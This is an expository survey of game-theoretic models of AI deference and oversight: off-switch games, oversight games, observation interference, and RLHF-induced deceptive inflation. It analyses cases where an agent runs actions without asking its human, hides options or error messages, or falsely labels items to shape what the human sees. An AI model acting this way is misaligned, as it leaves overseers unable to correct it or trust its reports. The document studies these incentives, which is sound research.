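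Garber and colleagues also prove a version of the result for cases where the condition holds only some of the time. If some of A's observations let it deduce that H knows what it has seen, then there is an optimal pair in which A waits whenever it makes one of those observations. A coding agent might have a reason to bypass H when it works in files she never reads, but not when she can see everything relevant on her own screen.

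Deference can fail even when A is less well informed than H. Suppose that in the lottery H still has the 80% gauge, and A has a separate gauge that is right 75% of the time, with independent errors. If A always waits, the payoff is still 1.88. But because the action was likely to be good from the start, a positive reading on A's gauge outweighs a negative one on H's. A does best by acting at once after a positive reading and waiting after a negative one, which raises the payoff to 1.94. This policy beats always waiting whenever A's gauge is right more than 72% of the time.

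Garber and colleagues expect capable systems to have private information, because such systems compute faster and have access to more sensors. Redundancy is therefore hardest to secure in the systems where the shutdown problem is most worrying.

### More information and fewer questions

Garber and colleagues show by example that A can wait for H less often when H learns more, or when A learns less, although the two halves of the proposition might suggest the opposite. "Less often" means that A waits after only some of the observations that led it to wait before, and after no new ones.

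One variant of the File Deletion Game adds a third possible version of H's system. The system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and A has one of two equally likely kinds of code.

| H's system | Code for 1.0 and 2.0 | Code for 1.1 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose H sees only the first digit of the version number. If the digit is 1, the code for 1.0 is worth −1/2 on average and the code for 1.1 is worth −1, so she refuses regardless of what she infers from A's request. If the digit is 2, she allows the code. A then does best by waiting with either kind of code, and the pair earns (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

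Suppose H can now see the full version number. She should still allow everything on 2.0, which leaves four policies for the other two versions. If A responds as well as it can, the pair earns 1 when she refuses on both, 1/2 when she allows on both, 5/6 when she allows only on 1.0, and 4/3 when she allows only on 1.1. Under this last policy, which earns the most, A's best response is to run the code for 1.0 without asking and to wait for her decision on the code for 1.1, so A asks H less than before even though she knows more.

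This happens because H can't see which kind of code A has, so she gives the same answer for both. If A waits with both kinds, they run on the same versions. A can get a different result for one kind only by not asking about it. With the full version number, H can prevent the crash worth −5 by refusing on 1.0, while still allowing the code for 1.1 on 1.1. But the same refusal would block the code for 1.0 on 1.0, which is worth +1. A avoids losing that point by running the code for 1.0 without asking. It also runs that code on 1.1, at a loss of 2, but H would have allowed it there anyway.

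The general rule is easiest to state in terms of the states in which the action goes ahead. Let $K$ be the set of A's observations on which it acts, $W$ the set on which it waits, and $R$ the set of H's observations on which she allows a request. The action goes ahead if

$$O^A\in K\quad\text{or}\quad(O^A\in W\ \text{and}\ O^H\in R)$$

Each choice of $K$, $W$ and $R$ makes the action happen in a particular set of states. An optimal pair gives the best set that H and A can reach. With only the first digit, H and A could not run the code in every state except the crash. They can do so with the full number, but only if A waits less.

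If H could also see the kind of code, A's observations would be redundant and it would go back to asking every time:

| What H sees | When A waits | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | With both kinds of code | 1 |
| Full version number | With the code for 1.1 only | 4/3 |
| Full version number and kind of code | With both kinds of code | 5/3 |

In the example for a less informed A, an assistant fixes bugs in H's code. H knows whether she is a novice or an expert programmer, and the assistant knows how many bugs her code has. All six combinations of skill level and bug count are equally likely. The assistant sometimes introduces new bugs, which matters more to an expert.

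| H | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three bug levels apart waits when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. When it waits, H accepts help if she is a novice and refuses it if she is an expert. The assistant therefore helps in exactly the states where help is useful, for an average payoff of 11/6.

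Suppose a designer removes the assistant's ability to tell "some" from "many", hoping to make it defer more. For an expert, the merged category is worth (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2 on average. If the assistant waited, an expert H would refuse, because accepting would also let through the −4 case. So the assistant goes ahead whenever there are more than a few bugs and asks only when there are few. The payoff falls to 5/3, and H no longer gets to decide on the case worth −1.

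These examples prove that such reversals can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they happen outside constructed games. Even so, a designer who gives H a better dashboard or takes a sensor away from A cannot assume that A will ask more often.

### Why the best payoff does not fall

More information never lowers the payoff of an optimal pair of policies, whether it makes A defer more or less. Garber and colleagues take this result from *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010). One arrangement of observations is more informative than another if adding noise to H's and A's observations separately turns the first into the second. The noise may depend on a shared coin toss, but not on a comparison of what H and A have seen. The theorem is that one arrangement does at least as well as another in every game with the same states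 if and only if it is more informative in this sense.

With better observations, H and A can always earn at least as much as before, because they can add the noise themselves and then follow their old policies. This is the two-player, common-payoff counterpart of the older theorem on free information that underlies the original off-switch game.

The requirement of separate noise matters because who has the information can matter more than how much H and A know in total. In one example, the state consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The action is worth +2 if they differ and −1 if they match. When H sees one number and A sees the other, together they know the whole state, but the best policy pair earns only 3/4. When H learns only whether the numbers differ and A learns nothing, they know less in total, but the best pair earns 1 because H knows the one fact that matters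 for the decision.

The theorem also assumes that H draws the right conclusion from A's request. If she ignores what the request implies, giving her better observations can lower the payoff.

### Is it a problem if A stops asking?

An optimal policy pair maximises H's expected payoff, so one could ask why it is a problem for A to run the legacy code without her. Garber and colleagues reply that understanding shutdown incentives is useful whether or not shutdown is good. They add that the payoff function is whatever H and A choose their policies to maximise. It may leave out part of what H cares about, because most such functions cannot express every human preference.

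Their second point is stronger, as changing one number in the File Deletion Game shows. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 also corrupts H's backups, so its true payoff is −13, but the payoff function still lists it as −1. If A follows the supposedly optimal policy, it runs that code without asking, and the pair's true average payoff is (3 − 13 + 5)/4 = −1.25. If A always waited, an H who knew the true payoff would refuse on both versions and get 0. But an H who also believed the payoff was −1 would allow everything on 2.0 and average −2, which is worse than the −1.25 she gets when A doesn't ask. So A's deference protects H from an error in the payoff function only if H doesn't make the same error.

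Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, doubt that strict deference is desirable. They prefer an assistant that asks when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. They also observe that in their examples, agents that fail to defer usually pause or fall back on a cautious action, and are unlikely to carry out the plan H has just rejected.

The File Deletion Game is a harder case. When the agent, A, has legacy code, it thinks failure is as likely as success. The human, H, knows the version number, which would settle the matter, and A could ask her without penalty. A is perfectly calibrated and still does best to go ahead without asking, even on version 1.0, where H would have pressed the off switch. She would have been wrong to press it in this game, but an observer who saw only that A had bypassed her could not distinguish this from a case in which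 A was mistaken about what she wanted.

### What the model still assumes

Garber and colleagues relax the assumption that H sees everything but keep most of the others. H and A share a payoff function, so the model leaves out the faulty agents that Carey studied. H is also assumed to be rational. *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* relaxes that assumption by examining several forms of bounded rationality in a model where H communicates her preferences to A.

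Asking H carries no penalty, and the example with three versions depends on this. When H sees only the first digit, A waits with both kinds of code. If each question reduced the payoff by more than a third of a point, A would do better to run the code for 1.0 without asking. The game also lasts a single round, so H cannot learn from the results of earlier decisions. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds penalties for asking and overseeing, as well as repeated rounds.

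In the basic game, H and A cannot exchange messages before they move, and A cannot affect what H observes. Garber and colleagues show that adding a limited communication channel can make A wait less. Emmons and colleagues study agents that can affect what the human observes.

The model also assumes that the structure of the game is common knowledge. H knows what kinds of things A can see, A knows what kinds of things H can see, and each knows that the other knows. Common knowledge does not ensure that they play an optimal pair of policies. The example with two numbers has two optimal pairs. In one, A acts on a 1 and waits on a 2, while H allows requests when her number is 1. In the other, A acts on a 2 and waits on a 1, while H allows requests when her number is 2. Either pair earns 3/4 on average, but if H follows one and A follows the other, they average 0, the same as if A had switched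 itself off. They therefore need some way to agree on a pair in advance.

Finding an optimal pair can also be difficult. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so the search may become infeasible as the number of possible observations grows. In the original game, A only has to compare the expected values of its three moves. An agent that learns a good but suboptimal policy for the harder game might defer more or less than the optimal one, and the theorems about optimal pairs do not show which.

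## Whether messages and requests for oversight restore deference

In the File Deletion Game, A runs legacy code without asking because H can't see which kind of code A has. If A can tell her "legacy" or "modern" and then waits, H knows both the version and the code, and the pair earns 2 instead of 7/4.

Garber and colleagues add messages of this kind to their game as "cheap talk", game theorists' term for messages that do not affect the payoff. After H and A have both observed, and before either acts, they simultaneously send each other one message from a fixed set. A larger set never lowers the payoff of an optimal pair, because the pair can ignore the extra messages. If A has at least as many messages as possible observations, it can report exactly what it saw. Its observations are then redundant, and in some optimal pair A always waits.

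By the same argument, if H can report everything she saw, then A never waits in some optimal policy pair. In the File Deletion Game, H could send A the version number and leave the decision to A, which would also earn 2. If both can report everything they saw without reducing the payoff, letting H decide earns no more than letting A decide.

The condition on A's messages is slightly stronger than necessary, because two observations can share a message if H would give the same answer to both, whatever she had seen herself. But the condition covers only the number of messages, not their length or whether H could understand them. An agent that has read a large codebase may have far more to report than fits in an approval prompt.

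### A channel that is one message too small

A channel that carries only part of what A knows can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues prove this with a game in which A sees x, y or z and H sees a number from 1 to 4. The four numbers are equally likely, while x and y each have a small probability $p$ and z has the remaining $1-2p$. The payoffs for x and y grow in proportion to $1/p$, so the rare cases matter as much as the common one.

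Each entry below is the action's payoff multiplied by the probability of A's observation. The expected payoff of a policy pair is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

| H sees | A sees x | A sees y | A sees z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The paper uses +1 instead of +1.5. With +1, the policy used to prove that A must wait less ties with one in which A always waits, so the claim does not quite follow. Using +1.5 breaks the tie.

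| Messages available to A | A's best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One, which tells H nothing | Always wait | 7.5 |
| Two | Wait on x and y, act on z | 9.875 |
| Three | Always wait | 10.375 |

With a single message, H cannot tell x from y, so she allows the action only when she sees 4. A benefits from waiting on z too, because her refusals avoid the two losses of 1 and give up only the gain of 1.5.

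With two messages, A can tell H whether it has seen x or y. H then allows the action on 1 and 4 for x, and on 2 and 4 for y, which is worth much more. But no message is left for z. If z shares a message with y, H allows the action on 2, where it loses 1, and refuses it on 3, where it would gain 1.5. Waiting on z now contributes 9 to the sum and acting contributes 9.5, so A acts on z without asking H.

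If $p$ is 0.01, the second message takes A from asking every time to asking 2% of the time, and a smaller $p$ can make requests arbitrarily rare. Garber and colleagues state that similar games exist for a channel of any size. But at $p$ = 0.01, the decisions that A still brings to H have 500 or 1,000 points at stake, while those it makes alone are worth about 10 at most. Many supervisors would want that division of labour, provided the payoff function is right about z.

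Messages from H to A can also, unexpectedly, make A wait more often. In another of their examples, A has five equally likely observations and H has four. Without messages, A waits on only one of its observations and switches itself off on the rest, because acting on any of them risks a loss of 30. If H can send one of two messages, A can narrow her observation to two of the four possibilities. A can then act safely in some cases and benefit from waiting in others. The payoff rises from 1 to 1.3, and A waits 40% of the time instead of 20%. With four messages, H could report exactly what she observed, and A would never need to wait. So widening the channel from H has no consistent effect on how often A waits.

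### A human who reads nothing into a request

These results assume that H works out what A's behaviour implies. Garber and colleagues also study an "A-unaware" human, who allows the action whenever its expected value is positive given her own observation, without considering why A asked. They cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about the other player. The A-unaware policy is also easy to compute, unlike an optimal pair of policies.

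Better information can make this H worse off. Suppose H can see a number from 1 to 3, A sees green or red, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| Number | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If H sees only whether the number is 3, she allows the action when the number is not 3, because the action is then worth 1/4 on average. A then waits on green and switches itself off on red, for a payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If H sees the exact number, she refuses the action when the number is 2, because it is then worth −1/2 on average. A can do no better than always waiting, and the payoff drops to 2/6 = 1/3.

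When H sees a 2, she refuses for fear of red, although A could have kept every red case away from her. If H knew that A asks only on green, she would allow the action on 2 and get a payoff of 1/2 with either kind of observation. Better information for A, by contrast, never lowers the payoff with an unaware H, because A can predict her policy and treat her as part of the environment, and so faces an ordinary one-person decision.

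### The warehouse robot

Tong models this kind of failure. H's values are known only to her, and A alone knows whether its proposal is harmful. A chooses whether to go ahead or ask. If A asks, H can trust the proposal or oversee it, which means stopping it if she thinks it is harmful. She cannot override A if it goes ahead without asking.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a high-speed grasp of an item on a top shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator cannot see from the floor. With the bracket broken, the stack topples with probability 0.70, at a loss of 1,000, and the robot drops the item with probability 0.20, at a loss of 700. The high-speed grasp is therefore worth −840 on average, while a safe grasp is worth +430.

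The operator thinks there is a 0.30 chance of a hazard, so she estimates that the grasp is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. She would want to stop it only if that chance were above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. If she infers nothing from a request, asking her lowers the payoff by 100 and doesn't change her decision. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, even though it knows the bracket is broken.

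Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then tells the operator that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot is unsure what she values. It gives a probability of 0.5 to her being someone who would want the hazardous grasp stopped, and otherwise she would be content to let it proceed. Compared with never asking, the arrangement gains

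$$0.30 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$$

points on average. With this operator and a broken bracket, it gains 740.

Tong gives the general conditions in terms of two probabilities. Let $q$ be the prior probability of harm, and let $b$ be the probability that H is someone who would want a harmful proposal stopped. Write $f_L$ for the worth of a safe proposal to her and $-f_H$ for that of a harmful one, so that here $f_L$ = 430 and $f_H$ = 840. The thresholds are

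$$b^* = \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{f_H - c_{\text{ov}}}, \qquad q^* = \frac{f_L + c_{\text{ov}}}{f_L + f_H}$$

where $c_{\text{ask}}$ and $c_{\text{ov}}$ are the costs of asking and overseeing. In the warehouse overseeing is free, so $b^*$ is about 0.12.

| How H treats a request | When A asks about a harmful proposal |
|---|---|
| As a sign of harm | $b > b^*$ |
| As no evidence either way | $b > b^*$ and $q > q^*$ |

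The first row does not depend on the prior $q$ because the request establishes whether there is a hazard. In the second row, a good safety record makes matters worse, because if hazards were rarer ($q$ = 0.05), the operator would be even more inclined to trust the robot but no more likely to hear about a broken bracket. Both conditions assume that H's values and the hazard are independent; Tong leaves the correlated case open.

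Always asking would not help the robot either. If a request comes with every grasp, it gives the operator no information, so she relies on her estimate of +49 and allows the grasp. In Tong's game the request is A's only message, and it is informative only if A sometimes doesn't send it. If the robot could attach the words "broken bracket", it could ask every time and still inform her, but it would lose 100 even on the safe grasps.

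The harm also depends on the robot being unable to call off the grasp itself. In the original off-switch game, A could switch itself off, and a robot with a similar option would not need the operator to believe it. Suppose the other kind of operator would gain $v$ points from the hazardous grasp. With $b$ = 0.5, calling off the grasp is better than going ahead whenever $v$ is below 840, and better than making a request that H understands whenever $v$ is below 200. Requests are most valuable when A knows the danger but is very unsure whether H would mind it.

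### When the game repeats

Over repeated rounds, H can learn about the hazard by watching what happens. Tong assumes that A's type stays the same, so a proposal that was harmful in one round is harmful in the next. This assumption fits a software agent with a lasting defect better than a robot that faces a different shelf each time.

Let $L$ be the distance between H's starting belief and $q^*$, measured in log-odds, and let $\eta$ be the average evidence of harm from one round. If A keeps making the same harmful proposal and carrying it out, the expected number of rounds before H's belief passes the threshold lies between

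$$\frac{L}{\eta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{L+M}{\eta}$$

where $M$ is the strongest evidence of harm that a single outcome can give. The result requires that outcomes carry some information and that every outcome possible with a harmful proposal is also possible with a safe one.

For instance, if the operator sees only a log that records a problem after 60% of hazardous grasps and 40% of safe ones, the bounds are 2.2 and 7.2 rounds, and the exact average is 5. The original warehouse breaks the second requirement, because a safe grasp never topples the stack, and the operator learns faster there. Even the mildest result of a hazardous grasp, a normal pick followed by some instability, is twice as likely with a hazard as without one. It raises her belief from 0.30 to 0.46, so one grasp is always enough, though she usually learns from a toppled stack.

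Tong also considers a policy in which A signals by asking for oversight. If its proposal is harmful, A asks in every round, and otherwise it never asks. H understands the request but acts on it only from the following round. This policy beats never asking if $b > b^*/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next round's payoff relative to the present one. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.12 to about 0.13.

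Comparing the signal with never asking overstates the signal's value. In the warehouse, a robot that stays silent for one round and then starts asking does 100 points better than one that asks from the beginning. H ignores the first request, so the hazardous grasp goes ahead either way, and she learns all she needs from its outcome. Early signalling is more useful when outcomes are hard to read, as with the 60/40 log. Tong does not compare early signalling with passive learning and leaves open which policy is best for repeated play.

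### A game in which both sides see the state

In Tong's model, A chooses whether to ask or go ahead, and H chooses whether to trust or oversee. These choices come from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), which adds them to a trained agent whose proposals it treats as fixed. In that earlier model, H and A both observe the full state and choose at the same time. As in Tong's version, H cannot intervene unless A asks.

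Their main theorem concerns a Markov potential game, in which one shared function $\Phi$ records how much either player gains by changing its own policy. The value of the game to each player is then $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on the other player's policy:

$$V^A = \Phi(\pi^A,\pi^H) + U^A(\pi^H), \qquad V^H = \Phi(\pi^A,\pi^H) + U^H(\pi^A)$$

Suppose A gains by going ahead in some state instead of asking. H's policy has not changed, so neither has $U^A$, and the gain must come from $\Phi$. H receives the same gain in $\Phi$, plus any change in $U^H$. Overman and Bayati assume that $U^H$ does not fall when A asks less (the ask-burden assumption), so A's extra autonomy cannot make H worse off.

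If H and A share a reward, both conditions hold automatically, and the theorem implies little more than that a gain for one is a gain for the other. This would remain true with partial observation, because H and A would still have the same expected payoff. But sharing a reward would not make A ask, since in the File Deletion Game, running legacy code without asking raises the expected payoff for both.

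Another theorem uses a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, requests and oversight. If at least one pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, then a safe pair with the smallest oversight penalty is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce that penalty alone without giving up safety. The theorem assumes perfect observation in its inputs, because the set of unsafe actions and the correction that follows when A asks and H oversees both depend on the true state. In the warehouse, a correction based on the true state would stop the grasp, but an operator who had to work out the correction from her own view would allow the grasp.

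Overman and Bayati loosen the assumption about the players' interests. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, and A does not lose by switching from asking to going ahead, the switch can lower H's value by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, that allows a loss of up to 40. They give no corresponding bound for differences in what H and A observe.

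They also trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model to play A and H on tasks involving tools such as email and smart locks. On risky steps, A asked 99.4% of the time and H oversaw 99.8%. On safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. This is good evidence that two learners can coordinate without exchanging messages, but it doesn't show whether a poorly informed supervisor would be effective, because the simulation makes a risky step safe whenever A asks and H oversees.

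### Messages from the human to the agent

In *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game*, H knows how much she values each option, and A has to infer this from a record of her choices. In the paper's example, she compares risottos with different amounts of butter, and A then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or let her choose. A has no private information about the food, so the model cannot produce the failures in the File Deletion Game or the warehouse.

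The paper recovers the main results of the original off-switch game with a realistic learning method. It adds that when messages have a cost, an A that is certain of H's values never defers, even if H makes no errors.

In a simulation with 1,000 randomly generated sets of preferences, whether A deferred depended on how it learned H's values. After 30 noisy comparisons, A never deferred when it used a method that produced a single best estimate of those values, but it sometimes did with three methods that kept track of uncertainty. However, as H sends more comparisons, A becomes less uncertain and has less reason to ask her.

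*The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* also proves that H does best to report her preferences honestly, because A uses them to serve her. The paper notes that this can fail when her choices contain random noise, because a momentary error can make a misleading message her best one. It leaves repeated games, where honesty might benefit her in the long run, to future work.

### Why the messages are true

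The four models differ in who has something to tell:

| Model | Known only to H | Known only to A | Who informs whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garber and colleagues, with messages | Her observation | Its observation | Either or both |
| Tong | Her values | Whether the proposal is harmful | A informs H by asking; H's corrections can inform A |
| Overman and Bayati | Nothing | Nothing | Neither needs to |
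| *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game* | Her values | Nothing | H informs A through her choices |

In every case where messages help, H and A share a payoff. When Garber and colleagues let A report its whole observation, their model includes no check on whether the report is true. A reports truthfully because H and A choose their policies together to maximise their shared payoff, and a false report would only lead H to a worse decision.

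Tong calls a request credible when H and A both understand what it means. In ordinary speech, a credible warning also comes from a speaker who has no motive to fake it, and here the shared reward removes that motive. An agent with other goals might lie or keep quiet. If the warehouse robot earned its own bonus for every completed grasp, the operator could no longer take its silence as a sign that the shelf was sound.

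## When the agent controls what the human sees

An assistant often decides which search results to show, which errors to log and how to describe its own work. Emmons and colleagues study this kind of influence in partially observable assistance games. H and A act over several steps and share a reward, which depends on preferences that only H knows. After each step they receive observations with probability

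$$O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$$

where $s'$ is the new state and $a^H$ and $a^A$ are the actions they have just taken. Since $a^A$ appears in the formula, A can change what H sees even when it changes nothing else.

Emmons and colleagues say that an action by A interferes with H's observations if A had another action that would have had the same effect on the state and the reward but given H a strictly more informative observation. "More informative" again means that adding noise to that observation could produce the one she received. A robot that hangs a sheet over the camera for no other purpose is interfering, but one that delivers a box to a room without a camera is not if it has no other way to make the delivery.

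### Hiding the options that will not work

In one example, H asks her terminal to list the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. Of the ten versions, some are available and some are compatible with her other software. The list shows only which versions are available, and A sees only which are compatible. A cannot send H a message, but it can remove versions from the list. H receives a payoff of 1 if she installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

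If all combinations with at least one workable version are equally likely, H picks a workable version from the full list about 53% of the time. If A removes the incompatible versions, every version left on the list works and she earns 1 every time. All optimal policy pairs in this game therefore require A to interfere, even though it shares H's goal and she is perfectly rational. She doesn't need to know that A has edited the list, because she can still choose well if she assumes it is unedited.

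This seems to contradict the theorem that better information never lowers the payoff of an optimal pair. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by applying the definition of interference to A's whole policy. An observer who knows only that A removed version 7 loses information about that version, but if A removes exactly the incompatible versions, an observer who knows this policy can tell from the list which versions work. A interferes at the policy level only if a different policy for that step would have the same effect on the state and the reward but give more information to an observer who knows the policy.

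They prove that some optimal pair never interferes in this sense. At each step, they pick, from A's optimal policies, the one that leaves H least uncertain about the state, as measured by entropy. If another policy had the same effects but gave her more information, H could add noise to what she saw and act as before, so the other policy would also be optimal. But it would leave her less uncertain, which contradicts the choice of the first policy.

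A designer who wants to forbid interference has to choose between these definitions. A ban on interfering actions is easier to enforce, but it would rule out the useful filter and lower H's average payoff from 1 to 0.53. A ban on interfering policies allows the filter, but H has to know what the filter removes, because the list could look just as ordinary if A removed every version that competed with a favoured supplier's. The policy-level definition also oddly counts some inaction as interference. If A knows that a door is locked and H does not, A interferes by not trying the handle, because trying it in front of H would have shown her that the door was locked.

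### When A has no reason to interfere

A does not need to interfere with H's observations if it has no private information, meaning that H's observation always determines A's. A can then show H everything, because she can work out when A would have interfered, disregard what the interference would have hidden, and act as she would have done. A also does not need to interfere if it can send H messages that convey everything it has observed. In the CUDA example, A could name a version that works. But Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text, because messages take time to read and H may misunderstand them.

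Both results allow H to respond optimally to A. Emmons and colleagues find two further reasons to interfere when she does not.

One reason for an agent A to interfere with what a human H sees is to learn her preferences. Suppose H must choose between two ordinary computers, one with an Intel processor and one with an AMD processor. Getting the brand she prefers is worth 1. Later, A will choose between a graphics-optimised computer and an ordinary one for her, and getting the type she prefers will be worth 10. A knows neither preference and considers both options equally likely in each case. If H sees the true specifications, she picks her preferred brand, but A learns nothing about which type she prefers, so they average 1 + 5 = 6. If A falsely labels one of the computers as graphics-optimised, her choice reveals which type she prefers. She then gets her preferred brand only half the time,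 but they average 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

H and A could also earn 10.5 without the false label by agreeing on a code in which choosing the first computer means "I prefer graphics". But few people would choose a computer they liked less to signal something about a different one. A's incentive to use the false label remains even if A can send messages to H or has no private information, because H is the one with information to convey. If H and A can both send unlimited messages, some optimal pair of policies avoids interference of either kind while H takes what she sees at face value.

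The other reason is to offset her errors. Suppose H must choose between two flags for a terminal command. The worse flag is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. H makes softmax errors with $\beta$ = 1. With the manual, she averages

$$\frac12\left(\frac{7}{1+e^{-7}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\right) \approx 3.862$$

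With the summary, she treats the better flag as worth 4 and averages $4/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 3.928$. A therefore does better to withhold the manual. The result depends heavily on the softmax formula. H picks the worse flag 27% of the time when she knows that only 1 point is at stake, but only 2% of the time when she thinks the difference is 4 points. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but its length does not enter the calculation. The manual becomes the better choice if H is erratic enough, with $\beta$ above about 1.3 on the scale of the off-switch game, where a higher $\beta$ means more errors. On the inverse scale, which Emmons and colleagues use, the manual is better below about 0.77.

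### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shop with five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. H sees one attribute of every product, and A sees the other attribute of some of them. A removes a fixed number of products, starting with those it expects to be worst, and H chooses among the rest with softmax errors. Removing a product gives H some of A's information but also takes away an option that H may have had good reason to like.

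They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When A could see two attributes and H chose almost at random, A did best to remove four products and in effect make the choice itself. As H became more careful, removing so many products became more harmful. When A saw nothing, every removal lowered the payoff. The extreme cases have exact solutions:

| Products removed | A sees all five, H makes no errors | A sees none, H makes no errors | A sees all five, H chooses at random |
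|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Even an A that sees all five of its attributes should leave a careful H two or three products to choose from.

### Training on what evaluators can see

An assistant that shares H's payoff can also have a reason to reveal its failures. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, A installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. H then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, which gives her 0. If A turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5.

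Reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach the opposite lesson, because it can select policies for $J_{\text{obs}}$, the return as H judges it, instead of the true return $J$. Lang and colleagues describe the resulting failures by comparing the true return $G(\vec s)$ of a sequence of states with the return $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)$ that H would estimate from what she saw:

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max(0,\ G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s))$$

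$E^+$ is the amount by which H overestimates the run and $E^-$ the amount by which she underestimates it. A bar over either symbol denotes its average over the runs that a policy produces. They then define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better and leads H to overestimate it more.
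- Overjustification: the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$. It sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

Their theorem, which assumes that each state always produces the same observation, covers the case where training selects a policy that is not truly optimal and would not have selected the truly optimal one. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on the identity

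$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Because this difference equals $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, the selected policy must have a higher $\bar E^+$ or a lower $\bar E^-$. A higher $\bar E^+$ meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar E^-$ meets the definition of overjustification.

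In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 points, and a failure that appears in the log subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, H cannot tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The suspicion in the table is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees such a log.

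| Policy | True return: 50% success, 50% suspicion | As H sees it | True return: 10% success, 90% suspicion | As H sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the honest policy is best, but training selects the one that hides errors. A hidden failure has a total reward of −5, but the human evaluator, H, scores a log with no error message at −2 because she thinks the assistant may have stopped after installing the drivers. She would have to suspect a hidden failure more than five-sixths of the time for honest logging to look better to her.

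But more suspicion can cause a different failure. When CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. With 90% suspicion, H scores that decision at −4.4 because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Training therefore selects a policy that attempts the installation and shows every error, even though the attempt will probably fail, because this looks better to H than a log with no errors. Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated evaluator's comparisons and found both failures where the theory predicted them.

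### Correcting for the evaluator's view

If H knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$, because she could calculate the average return without watching a run. A real evaluator rarely knows the policy she is helping to train. Lang and colleagues instead give the learning algorithm a correct model of what H believes after each observation, so that it can infer her values from her choices. This correction produced the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary training failed.

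It failed in the case with 50% success and 50% suspicion. A successful installation looks the same to H whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her feedback depends only on the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that overrates success with suppressed errors fits her choices just as well as the true one. The same ambiguity was present in one of the cases where the method worked, and Lang and colleagues attribute that result to luck. They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of H's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

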